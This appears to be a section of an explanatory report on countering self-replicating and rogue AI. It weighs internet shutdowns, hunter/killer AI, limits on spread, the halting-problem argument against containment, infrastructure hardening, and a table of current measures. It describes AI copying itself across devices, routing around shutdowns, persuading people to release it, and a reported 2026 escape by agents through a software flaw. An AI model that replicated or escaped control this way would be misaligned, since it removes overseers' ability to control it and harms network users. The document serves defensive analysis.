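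Shutting down the internet to stop a self-replicating AI would be difficult because the internet has no central switch. Vermeer considers disrupting the system that routes traffic between networks, which would require control of nearly all the largest network operators at the same time. Many of them are outside the United States. Disrupting the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses, looks easier because nine of the 12 organisations that run its central servers are American. But other computers store many of the addresses, so most lookups would fail only after about a day. An AI could also use the numerical addresses directly.

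Physically disconnecting the whole internet is not realistic either, because there are more than 1,000 exchange points where networks meet and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Closing the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points and important groups of cables would disrupt most traffic, but a capable AI might find routes through what was left. Even a successful shutdown would only stop copies from spreading and coordinating. The copies would still be running, and people would have to hunt for them without the internet.

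One type of AI tool, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would copy itself widely and use up the computing power that a rogue AI needs. Another, "hunter/killer AI", would find the rogue copies and delete them. Its makers could give it entire data centres to run on, while the rogue AI would have to find machines wherever it could. However, a hunter/killer AI under tight human control might be too weak to defeat the rogue AI, and one with more freedom could become a second rogue AI.

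Releasing one self-replicating program to fight another has a discouraging precedent. In August 2003, somebody released Welchia, a worm that removed the Blaster worm from Windows computers and installed the patch that would have kept Blaster out. But Welchia generated so much traffic that it disrupted networks too. Vermeer calls AI tools highly speculative but still thinks they are relatively more likely to work than the other options.

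Vermeer draws three conclusions. Existing tools probably can't reliably stop an AI that has already spread worldwide. Countries should plan together before a crisis, because acting alone at the last minute is risky and unlikely to be enough. And prevention is especially important because there may be no effective response. His analysis is a good argument for acting first against a very capable rogue AI, but a much weaker one for acting first against worms, because it leaves out the local measures that are most likely to work against them.

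For slow worms on household devices, Anthropic recommends making systems harder to infect, but also preparing for a world where such replicators "are here to stay", according to ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026).

Defenders can still limit the spread of self-replicating AI even if they accept that some copies will survive. In the simple model of spread, if they cut the number of new copies each copy makes from 3.3 to 1.2, the outbreak would level off at about 17% of the suitable machines instead of 70%. People already manage spam and old worms in roughly this way, by filtering what they can and designing services that keep working under attack. This approach seems sensible for a population of slow models on TV boxes, but it shouldn't be relied on against a hostile superintelligence.

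### Is containment impossible in principle?

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argued in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021) that a superintelligence cannot, in general, be contained by running it on an isolated computer and letting it act only when someone has established that its actions are safe. Their proof relies on the halting problem, which Alan Turing studied in 1936.

The halting problem is to write a program that can tell, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. No such program exists. If one did, somebody could write a new program that used it to predict whether the new program would stop, then did the opposite, making the prediction wrong.

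Alfonseca and colleagues apply this to containment as follows.

1. Suppose there were a perfect checker that could tell, for any program and input, whether running the program would harm people.
2. Take any harmless program T and any input I, and write a new program that first runs T on I and then, if T ever stops, does something harmful.
3. The new program causes harm if T stops, and causes none if T runs forever.
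4. The checker's verdict on the new program would therefore reveal whether T stops.
5. The checker would then solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so no perfect checker can exist.

They consider this relevant because a superintelligence could, in principle, run any program, so a checker that had to judge everything the superintelligence might do would have to work for every program.

The proof is valid, but it rules out only a single checker that gives the right answer for every possible program. It doesn't show that nobody can prove a particular program safe. A program that adds two numbers and stops is easy to judge. Computer scientists have also proved harder results, including that seL4, the core of a small operating system, does what its specification requires. A developer could in principle build only systems that permit such a proof.

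An imperfect checker could also be useful. If it blocked every program it couldn't confirm was safe, it would reject many safe programs but never let a harmful one through. Some forms of containment don't require predicting what a program will do. For example, a timer that cuts the power after an hour works whether or not the program would have stopped by itself.

Computer viruses are a helpful comparison. In the 1980s the computer scientist Fred Cohen used a similar contradiction to prove that no program can correctly identify every possible virus, but antivirus software still catches a great many viruses.

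A superintelligence would still be hard to contain, and the practical problems are a much better reason for pessimism than the halting problem. Nobody can prove that a large language model is safe in the way they can for seL4, because its behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers rather than on a design that people can check. A superintelligence might also find flaws in its container or persuade someone to let it out. OpenAI's agents were far from superintelligent, yet they escaped through a previously unknown software flaw in July 2026.

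An alternative is to protect the things a superintelligence might attack. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, an online essay, discusses a RAND paper that is optimistic about defending critical American infrastructure this way. Unlike confining a system where its developer built it, this approach would, if it worked, also protect against a superintelligence that obeyed a malicious owner or one whose weights were public. But defenders would have to protect every important target, because an attacker would need only one they had missed. Stronger infrastructure also wouldn't stop a system that gained power through money or persuasion.

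### What exists today

Most measures in use today come from ordinary computer security and would hinder an AI worm for the same reasons they hinder other attackers. The table shows their status as of early December 2026.

| Measure | Threat it mainly addresses | State |
|---|---|---|
| Replication tests | All three | In use by AISI and research groups; no threshold at the three leading American companies depends on them |
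| Protecting weights | Rogue closed models, superintelligence | In use, but possibly too weak against the best-resourced attackers |
| Removing hacking material from training | Worms, rogue open-weight models | In use at Moonshot, with a modest effect |
| Identity checks for renting GPUs | Rogue models that pay for machines | Ordinary account checks exist; stricter ones are a proposal |
| Monitoring for stolen computing power | Worms, rogue models | In use against cryptocurrency mining; telling unauthorised models from ordinary AI work is still a problem |
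| Tracking high-end chips | Rogue frontier models, superintelligence | Mostly a proposal |
| Patching, authentication and isolation | Worms, and any rogue model that has to break in | Widely available, unevenly used |
| AI that finds and fixes weaknesses | Worms | In use for finding flaws; automatic repair is at an early stage |
| International takedowns | Worms, rogue models | In use against conventional malware; no agreed plan for AI |
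| Electromagnetic pulse, internet shutdown, hunter/killer AI | Very capable rogue models, superintelligence | Studied only on paper |
| Proof that a system is safe to run | Superintelligence | Possible for some conventional programs, not for large language models |
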